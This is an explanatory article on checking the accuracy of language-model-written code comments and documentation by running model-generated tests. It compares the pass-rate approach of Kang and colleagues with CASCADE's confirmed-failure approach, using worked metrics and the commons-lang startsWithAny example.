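# Checking language models' claims with tests the models write

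## Claims, tests, and what a pass or a failure shows

Programmers write comments beside their code to explain in ordinary language what a function does, which inputs it accepts and what it returns. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so a comment can stay false for years without breaking anything. Language models write comments too. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) checked 540 model-written comments by hand. Even GPT-4, the best of the three models they tried, made a false statement in about a fifth of its comments.

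One way to look for such mistakes is to have a language model turn the comment into tests. A test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the outcome with an expected result. The test passes if the two match and fails otherwise, and a computer can check this without human judgement. Researchers disagree about what a pass or a failure shows about the comment. Some treat the share of passing tests as evidence that a comment is accurate, while others count only failures that a further check confirms. Critics object that generated tests tend to use whatever the code already does as the expected result. A related view is that expected results have to come from what the developers want the code to do.

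### One wrong word in a string library

The Apache Commons project's open-source library commons-lang provides small utility functions for the programming language Java. One of them, `startsWithAny`, takes a piece of text and a list of prefixes and returns true if the text starts with any of the prefixes. It checks each prefix with another method, `startsWith`, which treats "H" and "h" as different letters, but the documentation for `startsWithAny` described the comparison as "case insensitive".

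Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, which presents a tool for finding mismatches between code and documentation, use this method as their running example. A model that reads only the documentation can derive a test like this one:

```java
assertTrue(startsWithAny("HELLO world!", "hell"));
```

If case does not matter, "HELLO world!" starts with "hell", so the expected result is true. The code returns false, so the test fails, and the failure identifies the wrong word. A person reading the method could easily miss the error, because the code compares letters several calls deeper.

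People found this error without generated tests. Matthias Niehoff's bug report, Apache Commons' *StringUtils#startsWithAny has error in Javadoc*, said that either the documentation should change or the method should call a variant that ignores case. The documentation of a related method, `endsWithAny`, contained the same phrase. A separate report, Apache Commons' *endsWithAny is case sensitive*, gave a two-line example in which the method finds that "MIME/TYPE" ends with "TYPE" but not with "type". Apache Commons' *RELEASE-NOTES.txt* lists both reports under version 3.5.

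For `startsWithAny`, the developers kept the code and corrected one word of the documentation. The original feature request to Apache Commons supports that choice, since it was for a shorthand to replace a chain of `startsWith` calls, which are case-sensitive.

### Claim, test and code

The example has three parts, and any of them can be wrong. The claim is the statement in natural language, here that the method ignores case. The test is the program that checks the claim. The code is what the claim describes.

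The fewer people or models that write the code, the claim and the test, the more easily one misunderstanding can appear in more than one of them. For `startsWithAny`, people wrote both the code and the claim, and a model writes only the test. In the main experiment of Kang and colleagues, developers had written the code, but one model, GPT-3.5, wrote the comments and then the tests for them. A coding assistant may well write all three in a single session.

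It also matters whether the code or its description counts as correct. Someone checking whether a comment describes a function accurately takes the code as the standard. To find bugs, a developer instead checks the code against a specification, which states what the code is supposed to do. Documentation often serves as that specification, so developers may resolve the same mismatch by correcting the comment in one project and the code in another. Software engineers call the source of a test's expected result the test oracle. For the "HELLO world!" test, the oracle is the documentation.

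Kang and colleagues count a comment as inaccurate if any statement in it is false, so a long comment can be right in nearly every sentence, lead to many passing tests, and still count as inaccurate. They also hide the body of the method from the model that writes the tests, because a model with access to the code might base its expected results on the code instead of the comment. They give the model the comment, the method's name and inputs, and some surrounding information such as example tests.

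### What a failure can mean

A failing test may mean that the claim is false. Kang and colleagues give an example from a charting library. A model wrote a comment saying that a lookup method returns null, Java's marker for a missing value, when it does not recognise a column. The test derived from the comment looked up a column named "UnknownCol" and expected null, but the method threw an error. A reader can see from the test and its result which sentence of the comment is wrong.

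A failure may instead mean that the code is faulty. If the Apache developers had wanted `startsWithAny` to ignore case, the same test would have failed, and the right response would have been to change the code. The test's output doesn't show which situation applies, so somebody has to decide what the method should do.

Or the test may be bad. Kiecker and colleagues imagine a model that misreads "any of the prefixes" as "all of the prefixes". It would expect `startsWithAny("hello world!", "h", "he", "world")` to return false, since the text does not start with "world". Documentation and code agree that the answer is true, so this failure is a false alarm. (In their own version of the example the text begins with a capital H. They write that the test would fail on the original code, but the case-sensitive method returns false for that text, and the bad test passes by luck.)

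Bad tests also arise in less obvious ways. Kang and colleagues describe one case in which nearly all the tests failed, although the comment was accurate, because they needed a data file that did not exist on the machine. In another case, a comment warned that developers might remove a method in a future version. The model wrote a test to check that calling the method had no effect, which the comment did not say. The test failed because the method still worked normally.

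A faithful test checks exactly what the claim states. When the code is the standard and the claim is in doubt, a faithful test that reaches a false part of the claim should fail. It is therefore a common mistake to prefer a test generator whose tests pass on working code, as one naturally would in everyday programming, where a failing test is bad news. The "HELLO world!" test fails on code that its developers regard as correct, and that failure is the only evidence against the documentation. A programmer who changed the test until it passed would lose that evidence.

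A check in Apache Commons' own test file shows what such a repaired test would look like. It checks that "ABCXYZ" does not start with "abc". It passes and is a good test of the code, but it would be useless as a test of the old documentation because its expected result contradicts the claim.

### How a false claim can still pass

A false claim does not always produce a failure. It can get through in four ways, which `startsWithAny` illustrates:

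1. The test silently corrects the claim: the model reads "case insensitive", recalls or guesses how the method really behaves, and writes false as the expected result for "HELLO world!" and "hell".
2. The test comes from the code's behaviour: the model, or a tool working with it, looks at what the method returns and records that as the expected result.
3. The code contains the same mistake: if the developers had wanted a case-sensitive method but had written one that ignores case, the documentation and the code would agree with each other and both would be wrong.
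4. The test never touches the false part: a check that "hello world" starts with "hell" passes whether or not case matters.

If a claim about code repeats a mistake in the code, the claim is true when judged against the code and wrong only when judged against a specification.

For these reasons, Kiecker and colleagues treat a run in which every test passes as a lack of evidence for a mismatch, not as proof that the documentation and code agree. A pass can still give some information, but how much depends on how likely the test was to fail if the claim were false. A false claim about case could not have made the all-lower-case test fail, so its pass is no evidence about case.

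### Measuring how well the method works

Researchers measure such a method by running it on comments whose accuracy they already know and counting how many it flags as false. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are false. Recall is the share of false comments that the method flags. Specificity is the share of accurate comments that it does not flag. The table shows results for an invented method that flags 60 of every 100 false comments and 20 of every 100 accurate ones, first on a collection where half the comments are false and then on one where a tenth are.

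| | 100 false, 100 accurate | 100 false, 900 accurate |
|---|---|---|
| False comments flagged (true positives) | 60 | 60 |
| False comments missed (false negatives) | 40 | 40 |
| Accurate comments flagged (false positives) | 20 | 180 |
| Accurate comments left alone (true negatives) | 80 | 720 |
| Precision | 60 / 80 = 75% | 60 / 240 = 25% |
| Recall | 60 / 100 = 60% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Specificity | 80 / 100 = 80% | 720 / 900 = 80% |

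Both columns use the same method. Precision falls from 75% to 25% only because more of the comments are accurate, which creates more opportunities for false alarms. A precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of comments that are accurate. Kiecker and colleagues report results for an even mix and for one with 10% mismatches, because they expect mismatches to be rare in real projects.

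Some methods give each comment a score instead of a verdict. The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of a comment's tests that pass among those that compile and run. A user then has to pick a cutoff below which a comment counts as suspect, and precision and recall depend on that cutoff. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three accurate comments have pass rates of 100%, 90% and 60%, and two inaccurate ones have 80% and 50%. The accurate comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every accurate comment scores higher than every inaccurate one. ROC-AUC does not depend on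 the proportion of comments that are inaccurate, so a method can have a good ROC-AUC but poor precision when inaccurate comments are rare.

### Rule-based predecessors

Programs that compare comments with code are older than today's language models. In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) treated each mismatch as either a bug or a bad comment, and remarked that, unlike code, "comments cannot be tested to see if they are still valid". Their tool therefore extracted rules from comments and searched the source code for violations, without running tests. It found 60 mismatches in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, which the researchers sorted into 33 bugs and 27 bad comments. Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by the time of publication. In two nearly identical cases, one in Linux and one in Mozilla, a comment required a function's caller to hold a lock, which stops two parts of a program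 from changing the same data at once, and a caller did not hold it. The Linux developers fixed the code, while a Mozilla developer replied that the comment should have been removed. iComment could read comments on only two topics, locks and the rules for calling functions.

Tan, Marinov and colleagues (2012), in *@tComment*, did run tests, but only of claims about null in Javadoc, Java's standard format for documentation. Their tool searched the tagged lines on parameters and errors for the word "null", used a few keyword rules to infer whether a null input should cause an error, and checked this with randomly generated tests. On seven projects it found 29 real mismatches and raised 39 false alarms. Developers had fixed five of the mismatches by publication, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code. The rules were crude. They treated a negation within three words of "null"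 as a ban on null, so the tool misread "if non-null" in the description of an optional filter. Blasi, Goffi and colleagues (2018), in *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications*, went beyond null with Jdoctor, which translates the tagged lines on parameters, return values and errors into Java conditions. Its translations reached a precision of 92% and a recall of 83%, though on a sample limited to comments that the researchers could themselves express as code. For return values, the type of line that contained the false claim about `startsWithAny`, precision was 71% and recall was 69%. Jdoctor also found an error in Google's Guava library much like the one in commons-lang. The documentation of a method that checks for no matching characters referred to "every character", and the condition derived from it failed when run. But Jdoctor had to match each phrase to a single existing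 element of the code, so it could not translate "the sorted array", which takes a loop to check, or a comparison such as "if xval and yval have different sizes". Neither @tComment nor Jdoctor checked the untagged prose that makes up the main description in a typical Javadoc comment.

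## The case for the pass rate as evidence of accuracy

Tools such as Jdoctor could test a comment only if its wording fitted their rules. A language model can attempt a test for almost any sentence, though some of its tests will be wrong. Kang and colleagues argued in June 2024 that the method can work even if a fair number of the tests are wrong. If tests written from accurate comments pass more often than tests written from inaccurate ones, the pass rate is evidence of a comment's accuracy, even if nobody has checked the individual tests. They called the idea document testing and tried it on comments written by language models of that time.

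### How often the comments were wrong

Kang and colleagues had three models each describe the same 180 Java methods, which gave 540 comments. The models were the open-source StarCoder and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The methods came from projects in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs often used to evaluate debugging tools. The researchers took public methods from files that developers had edited to fix one of those bugs, and chose the ones with the longest human-written comments, partly because a detailed reference makes a generated comment easier to check. They asked each model for a detailed comment explaining every piece of functionality, using the prompt in the *Supplementary Material for “Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments”* (2024). Long comments have more room for mistakes, so the error rates would probably be lower for one-line summaries.

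The first author compared every comment with the human-written one, the method's code and the code of the methods it called. About half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. The second author independently labelled a subset and discussed it with the first author, whose original labels matched the final ones in 87% of cases. If the remaining labels are about as reliable, roughly one in eight is open to dispute, which alone would keep any detector from a perfect score.

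Later models still make false statements about code. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) put questions from real code reviews to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On average, 58.3% of the answers contained a false statement. The benchmark has only 15 questions, and answering them takes harder reasoning than describing one method, so the figure is not comparable with the shares for comments.

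Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's inaccurate comments into four types:

| Type of error | Example | Can a test reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The comment allows every compression method on a list, but the developers support only four of them | Rarely, because the code may not show what the developers meant |
| Reference to something that does not exist | The comment on `getOptions` mentions a method `addOption(Option)`, which the relevant classes lack | Rarely |
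| Missing context | The comment promises that a returned object holds start and end positions in the source code, but the object has no such fields | Often |
| Misread code | The comment promises an error when a parameter is zero or negative, but the code in the prompt returns NaN ("not a number") | Often |

In the missing-context example, GPT-3.5 was not given the class of the returned object. In the last example, it was given the relevant line and still described it wrongly, which suggests that more context would not prevent every error. The two types of error that tests can often detect were also the more common ones. Two further comments fitted none of the four types because the model had described the example method in the prompt instead of the target method.

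### Nine detectors that found no difference

Before trying tests, the researchers checked whether existing methods could pick out the inaccurate comments. They used 141 of GPT-3.5's 180 comments, leaving out the 39 whose accuracy they could not judge unambiguously. Those comments are probably also the hardest for a detector, so the results cover the easier cases.

The researchers tried nine methods. Deep-JIT and DocChecker are neural networks that other researchers had trained to spot mismatches between comments and code. For two more methods, they asked GPT-3.5 directly, with and without step-by-step reasoning. BLEU and SentenceBERT compare the generated comment with the human-written one, BLEU by counting shared word sequences and SentenceBERT by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The researchers used CodeT5 and CodeBERT to measure how similar the comment was to the code. The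 ninth method, CID, looks for wrong answers in conversations about software libraries.

The researchers ran two statistical tests for each method to check whether its scores differed between accurate and inaccurate comments. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if scores and accuracy were unrelated, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The lowest of the 18 p-values was 0.156.

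The similarity measures failed because a comment that says "case sensitive" instead of "case insensitive" is wrong but can still match the human-written text almost perfectly. The negative result as a whole deserves more caution because the sample had only 141 comments. In a sample that small, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.58 would miss significance more often than not. The experiment therefore rules out a strong relation for these methods, but not a weak one.

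Newer results agree in part. Kiecker and colleagues retrained DocChecker and measured a precision just below 50% on an even mix of accurate and inaccurate documentation, where guessing would give 50%. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 existing methods on descriptions of 2,055 Python and Java functions. Measures of similarity to a human-written text barely correlated with human ratings of accuracy on Python and correlated weakly on Java, at most about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Newer models that judged the descriptions directly reached about 0.4, so that approach has improved since GPT-3.5. But the researchers had told a model to put at least one error into every description, and planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

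### From a comment to a score

Document testing first collects what a test writer needs to call the method. This includes the method's name and inputs, the name of its class, the constructors that create objects of that class, and some example tests from the project, but not the method's body.

GPT-3.5 then works in two stages. First, it lists properties that a test could check, each in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", and copies the part of the comment that supports each one. For the old documentation of `startsWithAny`, one property might be "WHEN the text starts with a prefix that differs only in case, THEN the method returns true". Second, it is told to write three tests for each property, with different inputs, and to check nothing else. When Kang and colleagues skipped the first stage, the model often wrote tests that had little to do with the comment.

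Finally, the program inserts each test into the most similar test file in the project, compiles it and runs it. It discards tests that do not compile, since they neither pass nor fail. This rule can hide one type of error in the table. A test of the comment on `getOptions` would naturally call `addOption(Option)`, but that method does not exist, so the test would not compile and the program would discard the clearest sign that the comment was wrong.

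Not every project has tests to serve as examples, so the researchers also tried tests from EvoSuite, a program that generates tests without a language model, and got comparable results. They had to replace the strings and numbers in those tests with dummy values because GPT-3.5 tended to copy them.

The researchers used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, to turn passes and failures into a score. Let p1 be the chance that a generated test passes if the comment is accurate, and p2 the chance that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. The tests can be imperfect, but p1 must be larger than p2.

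The calculation is simplest with odds. If four comments in five are accurate, the odds that a given comment is accurate are 4 to 1 before any test has run, and these are the prior odds. Each pass multiplies the odds by p1/p2, which is more than 1. Each failure multiplies them by (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), which is less than 1. After all the tests have run, the result is:

```
odds = prior odds × (p1/p2)^passes × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))^failures
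```

Suppose p1 is 0.8 and p2 is 0.6. A pass then multiplies the odds by 4/3 and a failure halves them. With prior odds of 4 to 1, eight passes and two failures give

```
4 × (4/3)^8 × (1/2)^2 ≈ 10.0,   a probability of 10.0/11.0 ≈ 0.91
```

while five passes and five failures give

```
4 × (4/3)^5 × (1/2)^5 ≈ 0.53,   a probability of 0.53/1.53 ≈ 0.35
```

Someone who only wants to rank comments can use a simpler score. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The prior odds are the same for every comment, so they drop out of the ranking. Dividing what remains by log(p1/p2), which is positive, leaves:

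```
score = passes − w × failures
w = −log((1 − p1)/(1 − p2)) / log(p1/p2)
```

Kang and colleagues print the fraction for w upside down. In the example, the correct weight is about 2.4, so one failure cancels between two and three passes. The printed formula gives about 0.42, which would make a failure count for less than a pass. The inverted weight can reverse a ranking. A comment with three passes and no failures has a 0.90 probability of being accurate, and one with nine passes and three failures has a 0.87 probability. The correct weight gives them scores of 3 and 1.8, but the inverted weight gives 3 and 7.8. The error did not affect the experiments, because the researchers chose values of w directly instead of calculating them from p1 and p2.

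The formula also treats the tests as independent, but three tests that share one misreading of the comment are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. *B4* (2024), a paper on Bayesian scoring of generated programs, acknowledges the same problem.

### A real difference and a weak filter

Kang and colleagues ran the procedure five times on the 141 comments. Tests from accurate comments passed more often than tests from inaccurate ones (p = 0.002). The difference grew when they limited the inaccurate comments to those that misdescribed the code's behaviour, which are the errors that tests can detect. They left out the other inaccurate comments from then on. Users could not do the same, because they don't know in advance which type of error a comment contains, so the figures that follow somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice.

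The score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.67 at best, so an accurate comment outscored an inaccurate one about two times in three. On StarCoder's comments it reached 0.63. A rival method, CodeBERT's similarity measure, had seemed to do well on GPT-3.5's comments, but the StarCoder test showed that this was a fluke. There it scored 0.35, so it ranked inaccurate comments above accurate ones more often than not.

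The researchers report p-values below 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹, depending on the test, for the relation between score and accuracy. These values are surprisingly small for a sample of about 140 comments, where a ROC-AUC of 0.67 corresponds to a p-value of around 0.002, so the calculation probably counted each comment five times, once per run. Repeating a run shows that the score is stable but adds no new comments. Even a p-value of 0.002 makes chance an unlikely explanation, and none of the nine other methods came close to that value.

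A score can be significantly related to accuracy and still be a poor filter. As an illustration, the researchers rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and rejected every comment below 0.8. This removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. The table applies those rates to 100 comments, 20 of them inaccurate, which is about the share for GPT-4.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Share inaccurate |
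|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 comments | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Kept by the filter | 57.6 | 10.8 | 16% |
| Rejected by the filter | 22.4 | 9.2 | 29% |

The share of false comments falls only from 20% to about 16%, and the project loses more than two accurate comments for every false one it removes. Few teams would accept automatic deletion with that error rate. The score is more useful for guiding a human reviewer. A reviewer who read 32 comments that the filter rejected would find about nine false ones, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size. That is a modest gain for the work of generating and running the tests.

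Medicine offers a parallel. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) examined genetic variants that differ in frequency between people with and without a disease. For type 2 diabetes, 12 variants had p-values as low as 10⁻³⁴, yet together they reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.64. The paper cites a recommendation that a test should exceed 0.75 before doctors use it to screen people at increased risk. With a large enough sample, even a small average difference between two groups can produce a very low p-value, but a larger sample doesn't reduce the overlap between the groups, and a filter's accuracy depends on that overlap.

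The ROC-AUC of document testing might rise with better models, since a model that writes fewer wrong tests would raise p1. Nobody could check this by simply rerunning the original program, because its developers published no implementation, as Kiecker and colleagues note.

### One false statement among ten

Kang and colleagues varied the weight w between 1/100 and 100 and got the best results above 10. The number of failures then determines nearly the whole ranking, and the number of passes only breaks ties. The Bayesian formula gives such a high weight only if tests of accurate comments almost never fail. For instance, it gives about 11 when p1 is 0.98 and p2 is 0.80.

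The researchers attribute the result to their labelling rule, under which one false statement makes a whole comment inaccurate. The formula assigns every test of an inaccurate comment the same chance of passing, p2, but most of those tests check true statements and pass about as often as the tests of a fully accurate comment.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of this effect. Suppose a comment makes ten statements, each statement has three tests, and tests of true statements pass 90% of the time. If all ten statements are true, 27 of the 30 tests pass on average, a rate of 0.90. If one statement is false and its tests pass only 20% of the time, the average falls to 27 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 24.9 passes, a rate of 0.83. By chance, about one in six fully accurate comments would also have five or more failures among their 30 tests, and so a pass rate of 0.83 or lower.

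The imbalance is similar in real tests. Kiecker and colleagues generated an average of 8.4 tests per method, and when their tool exposed a false statement, usually only one or two of the tests had revealed the error.

A pass is weak evidence for the same reason. *CVeDRL* (2026), on using generated tests to check generated programs, includes a calculation that also applies to comments. Let p be the chance that a test's expected result is right and r the chance that the test reaches the fault, if there is one. A pass then raises the probability that the program is correct only if p is greater than 1/(1 + r). If tests reach the fault half the time, more than two thirds of them must have the right expected result. If they reach it one time in ten, the requirement rises to about 91%. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that a faulty program passes every test whose expected result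 is wrong. *BACE* (2026), which also concerns generated programs, instead gives a wrong program separate chances of passing a valid test and a broken one.

Counting failures is better than averaging over all tests, but it penalises length. If one test in ten fails by mistake, an accurate comment with 30 tests will have three failures on average, and an accurate comment with six tests will have 0.6. With a weight of 100, the longer comment will usually rank lower. Longer comments are also more likely to contain a real error, so some of the score's success may come from length alone, which none of the nine methods in the comparison measured.

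Scoring each statement separately avoids most of the dilution. In the example with ten statements, one rule might flag a comment when at least six of its 30 tests fail. It would catch 38% of the comments with a false statement and wrongly flag 7% of the accurate ones. Another rule, using the same tests, might flag a single statement when all three of its tests fail. It would catch the false statement 51% of the time and wrongly flag a statement in 1% of the accurate comments. These figures assume that the tests fail independently. Three tests of one statement may well fail together because of a shared misreading, and the second rule would then wrongly flag statements in more than 1% of the accurate comments.

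Evidence from a recent coding assistant also supports judging accuracy by individual statements rather than whole responses. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined 678 responses that Claude, Anthropic's model, gave while writing a program of 21,000 lines. Leith split the responses into separate statements and had two models check about 3,900 of them against the code and the project's history. A human then reviewed 400 of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in every category. About 6% of simple factual statements were wrong, as were about 10% of explanations of how code worked or why something had failed. But 22% to 23% of whole responses contained at least one such error. The rate is higher for responses because each can contain several statements. At an error rate of 6%, four independent statements have a 22% chance of including a false one. A reader who learns only that a response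 contains an error still has to find it among statements that are mostly true.

Splitting a text into sentences doesn't necessarily make the score for the whole text more accurate. In Bae and colleagues' method, a model judges each sentence separately and the results are averaged. The method agreed with human ratings better than any of the 13 methods it was compared with, with an average correlation of 0.46 on Python and 0.48 on Java. But much of the advantage came from giving the model extra information about the surrounding code. Without that information, the method scored 0.404 on Python, against 0.400 for the best competing method, which judged the description as a whole, and its lead on Java was 0.03. Averaging again dilutes the effect of any one sentence on the score, so the main benefit of splitting is knowing which sentence to look at.

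The best example in the study by Kang and colleagues has this form. GPT-3.5's comment on the lookup method in the charting library was mostly right, and a pass rate for the whole comment might not have raised suspicion. But the failing test included a note stating the property it checked, "WHEN the column key is not recognized, THEN the method does return null", which showed which clause was false.

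Results for each statement also help with the first of the study's two failure examples, where an accurate comment had a low pass rate because a data file was missing. The tests tried to build a web address object from the file, got null instead, and failed regardless of which property they were meant to check. Only the tests that dealt with null addresses passed. The pass rate alone doesn't distinguish this comment from a thoroughly false one. But a comment is unlikely to be wrong about nearly everything except null, so a list of the failures by property suggests a common cause.

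In the second failure example, the model read a warning that a method might be removed and invented the property that calling the method has no effect. Scoring by statement does not protect against this mistake, because every test of an invented property may fail, just as the tests of a false statement would. A developer could catch the mistake by comparing the property with the excerpt the model had to copy beside it, but a person would have to do this for every failure. Kang and colleagues expected that developers would not use the technique on documentation written by people until the tests followed comments much more faithfully and so raised fewer false alarms.

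## The case for counting only confirmed failures

Document testing tolerates wrong tests as long as accurate comments pass more often on average. Kiecker and colleagues focus instead on the developer who has to check every reported mismatch. They cite research showing that frequent false alarms from static analysis tools, which look for bugs without running the program, wasted developers' time and put them off using the tools. On this view, a missed mismatch leaves a project no worse off than before, while a false alarm wastes developers' time and makes them less willing to read the next report.

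Generated tests are wrong often enough to matter. In experiments by Kiecker and colleagues, an average of 2.4 tests per method failed on the real code. About two of those also failed on a second version of the method that a model had written from the documentation, so those tests were probably wrong. The researchers conclude that a failing test justifies a report only if something else confirms it, and they draw no conclusion from a passing test.

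### How CASCADE confirms a failure

CASCADE, their tool, gets its confirmation by having a language model write the method again. It treats each method as follows:

1. As in document testing, a model first lists the behaviours in the documentation that a test could check.
2. CASCADE sets up an empty test for each behaviour, and the model fills the tests in with the help of information about the class, such as its constructors and other methods.
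3. CASCADE runs the tests on the project's real code. If they do not compile, the model sees the error messages and gets up to three attempts to repair them. If they still do not compile, or if they all pass, CASCADE stops without a report.
4. If at least one test fails, the model receives the class without the body of the method and writes a new body that follows the documentation.
5. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new code and compares the two sets of results.

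Each test then has one of four combinations of results. The examples in the table are possible tests of the old documentation of `startsWithAny`.

| Real code | New code | What CASCADE concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Nothing | "hello world" starts with "hell" |
| Fail | Fail | The test is probably wrong, so ignore it | The text has to start with every prefix on the list |
| Fail | Pass | The documentation and the real code probably disagree | "HELLO world!" starts with "hell" |
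| Pass | Fail | The new code is probably wrong, so ignore the whole method | "Hello" does not start with "a", but the new code always returns true |

CASCADE reports a mismatch if at least one test fails on the original code but passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse. A wrong test can therefore cause a false alarm only if the new code contains a matching mistake. The researchers consider this unlikely because, according to work they cite, models write code more reliably than tests. The protection is weaker if the model misreads the documentation in the same way when writing the test and the code.

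### Seventy-one errors that developers had corrected

To measure how well this works, Kiecker and colleagues needed documentation known to be wrong. They searched the history of 28 open-source Java projects for changes that mentioned "Javadoc" and checked 4,474 of them by hand. They kept changes in which a developer had corrected a false description without changing the code, and excluded typo corrections, formatting changes and newly added documentation. They found 107 methods this way, and could still compile and run the old project versions for 71 of them.

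Of the consistent pairs of code and documentation, 71 were the corrected versions of the same methods. The other 743 were documented methods from the same classes that the developers had left alone when they made the correction. The researchers assume that a developer who fixed one description would have noticed errors in the neighbouring ones. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit correction. Some of the 743 descriptions may be wrong, and a correct report about one of those would count as a false alarm.

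All 71 errors come from well-known public projects, and the corrections date from 2004 to 2024, so the model may have seen many of the methods in training. Kiecker and colleagues raise this objection against other datasets, but it applies to theirs as well. A model that had memorised the real `startsWithAny` might write case-sensitive code despite the documentation. The "HELLO world!" test would fail on both versions, so CASCADE would ignore it. Memorised code could hide real errors and make CASCADE look worse than it is.

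The researchers compared CASCADE with three other approaches. The simplest was to ask a language model directly, for which they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model which CASCADE also used. They asked it whether the code and documentation were consistent and, separately, whether there was an inconsistency. They asked each question once with the method alone and once with its whole class, and also combined the four answers by voting. The other two approaches were DocChecker and C4RLLaMA, another model trained to find mismatches. The researchers tested each of these two on whole comments and line by line.

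| Method | Precision, half mismatched | Recall | Specificity, half mismatched | Precision, 10% mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?", whole class | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| "Inconsistency?", whole class | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| At least three of four answers | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| All four answers | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| DocChecker, line by line | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
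| C4RLLaMA, line by line | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| CASCADE | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

CASCADE has by far the highest precision but misses about four in five mismatches. DocChecker finds nearly all of them only because it flags almost everything.

Each method is available both before and after its correction, so a report on the faulty version can be checked against the corrected one. CASCADE correctly flagged 15 of the 71 faulty versions. It also flagged the corrected versions of two of those 15, which were its only false alarms on the 71 corrected versions. A report that remains after the developers have fixed the error was probably about something else, so two of the 15 correct reports may have been correct by luck.

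### What the second run adds

Kiecker and colleagues also measured simpler versions of the tool on the evenly split set. The first reports a mismatch whenever any test fails on the real code. The second reports one only if a test changes from fail to pass. The full version also rejects methods where a test changes from pass to fail.

| Rule | True reports | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
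| Any failing test | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| At least one change from fail to pass | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Full rule | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly different figures in places, and the counts in its table add up to 70 mismatched and 72 consistent pairs instead of 71 each. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison.)

Nearly all the gain in precision comes from running the tests on the new code. The last condition removes one more false alarm but also removes two true reports, a difference too small to show whether it helps.

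The rules are easier to compare by likelihood ratio, which is the share of mismatched pairs that trigger a report divided by the share of consistent pairs that do. A report multiplies the odds of a mismatch by this ratio. A failing test occurs in 59% of mismatched pairs and 38% of consistent ones, a ratio of about 1.6. The full rule produces a report for 21% of mismatched pairs and 2.8% of consistent ones, a ratio of about 7.7. The 7.7 is uncertain because it depends on only two false alarms. CASCADE raised 31 false alarms across all 814 consistent pairs, and using that rate lowers the ratio to about 5.5.

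The same counts show how informative the discarded failures were. The last column of the next table gives the probability of a mismatch after each result, assuming that one pair in ten is mismatched.

| Result for a method | Mismatched pairs | Consistent pairs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a mismatch, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, confirmed by the full rule | 15 | 2 | 7.7 | 46% |
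| Failure, not confirmed | 26 | 25 | 1.1 | 11% |
| No failing test | 29 | 45 | 0.7 | 7% |

The best evidence for counting only confirmed failures is that unconfirmed failures were about as common in consistent pairs as in mismatched ones. A pass rate would treat unconfirmed failures as evidence against the documentation, although in this experiment they mostly added noise. However, ignoring them means missing 26 of the 41 mismatches in which some test failed, though the mismatch may not have caused every failure.

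A developer learns a little when no test fails, but even less when there is no report, because unconfirmed failures also go unreported. CASCADE produced no report for 55 of the 70 mismatched pairs and 70 of the 72 consistent ones, including methods whose tests never compiled. A developer who was 90% confident in a piece of documentation should therefore be about 92% confident after CASCADE reports nothing.

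### Why precision falls when mismatches are rare

CASCADE's precision drops from 0.88 to 0.39 when one pair in ten is mismatched. The 71 mismatched pairs are the same, so the number of true reports stays at 15, but there are now 639 consistent pairs, which produce about 23 false alarms. Most of the drop comes from the larger number of consistent pairs. The rest comes from a slightly higher rate of false alarms among the 743 additional pairs, about 4% compared with 3% among the corrected ones.

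In well-maintained projects, mismatches may be much rarer than one in ten. Suppose 100 of 10,000 methods have false documentation. At the rates measured on the full dataset, CASCADE would find 21 of them and raise about 380 false alarms, a precision of 5%.

Kiecker and colleagues also ran CASCADE on current versions of 34 projects and built versions of the tool for C# and Rust. They list results for nine projects:

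| Project | Language | Functions checked | True reports | Of these, sent to maintainers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| commons-lang | Java | 986 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| commons-text | Java | 575 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Atmosphere | Java | 543 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| JFreeChart | Java | 4,823 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Jellyfin | C# | 93 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Bogus | C# | 211 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SharpZipLib | C# | 91 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
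| RustQuant | Rust | 186 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| glam-rs | Rust | 248 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
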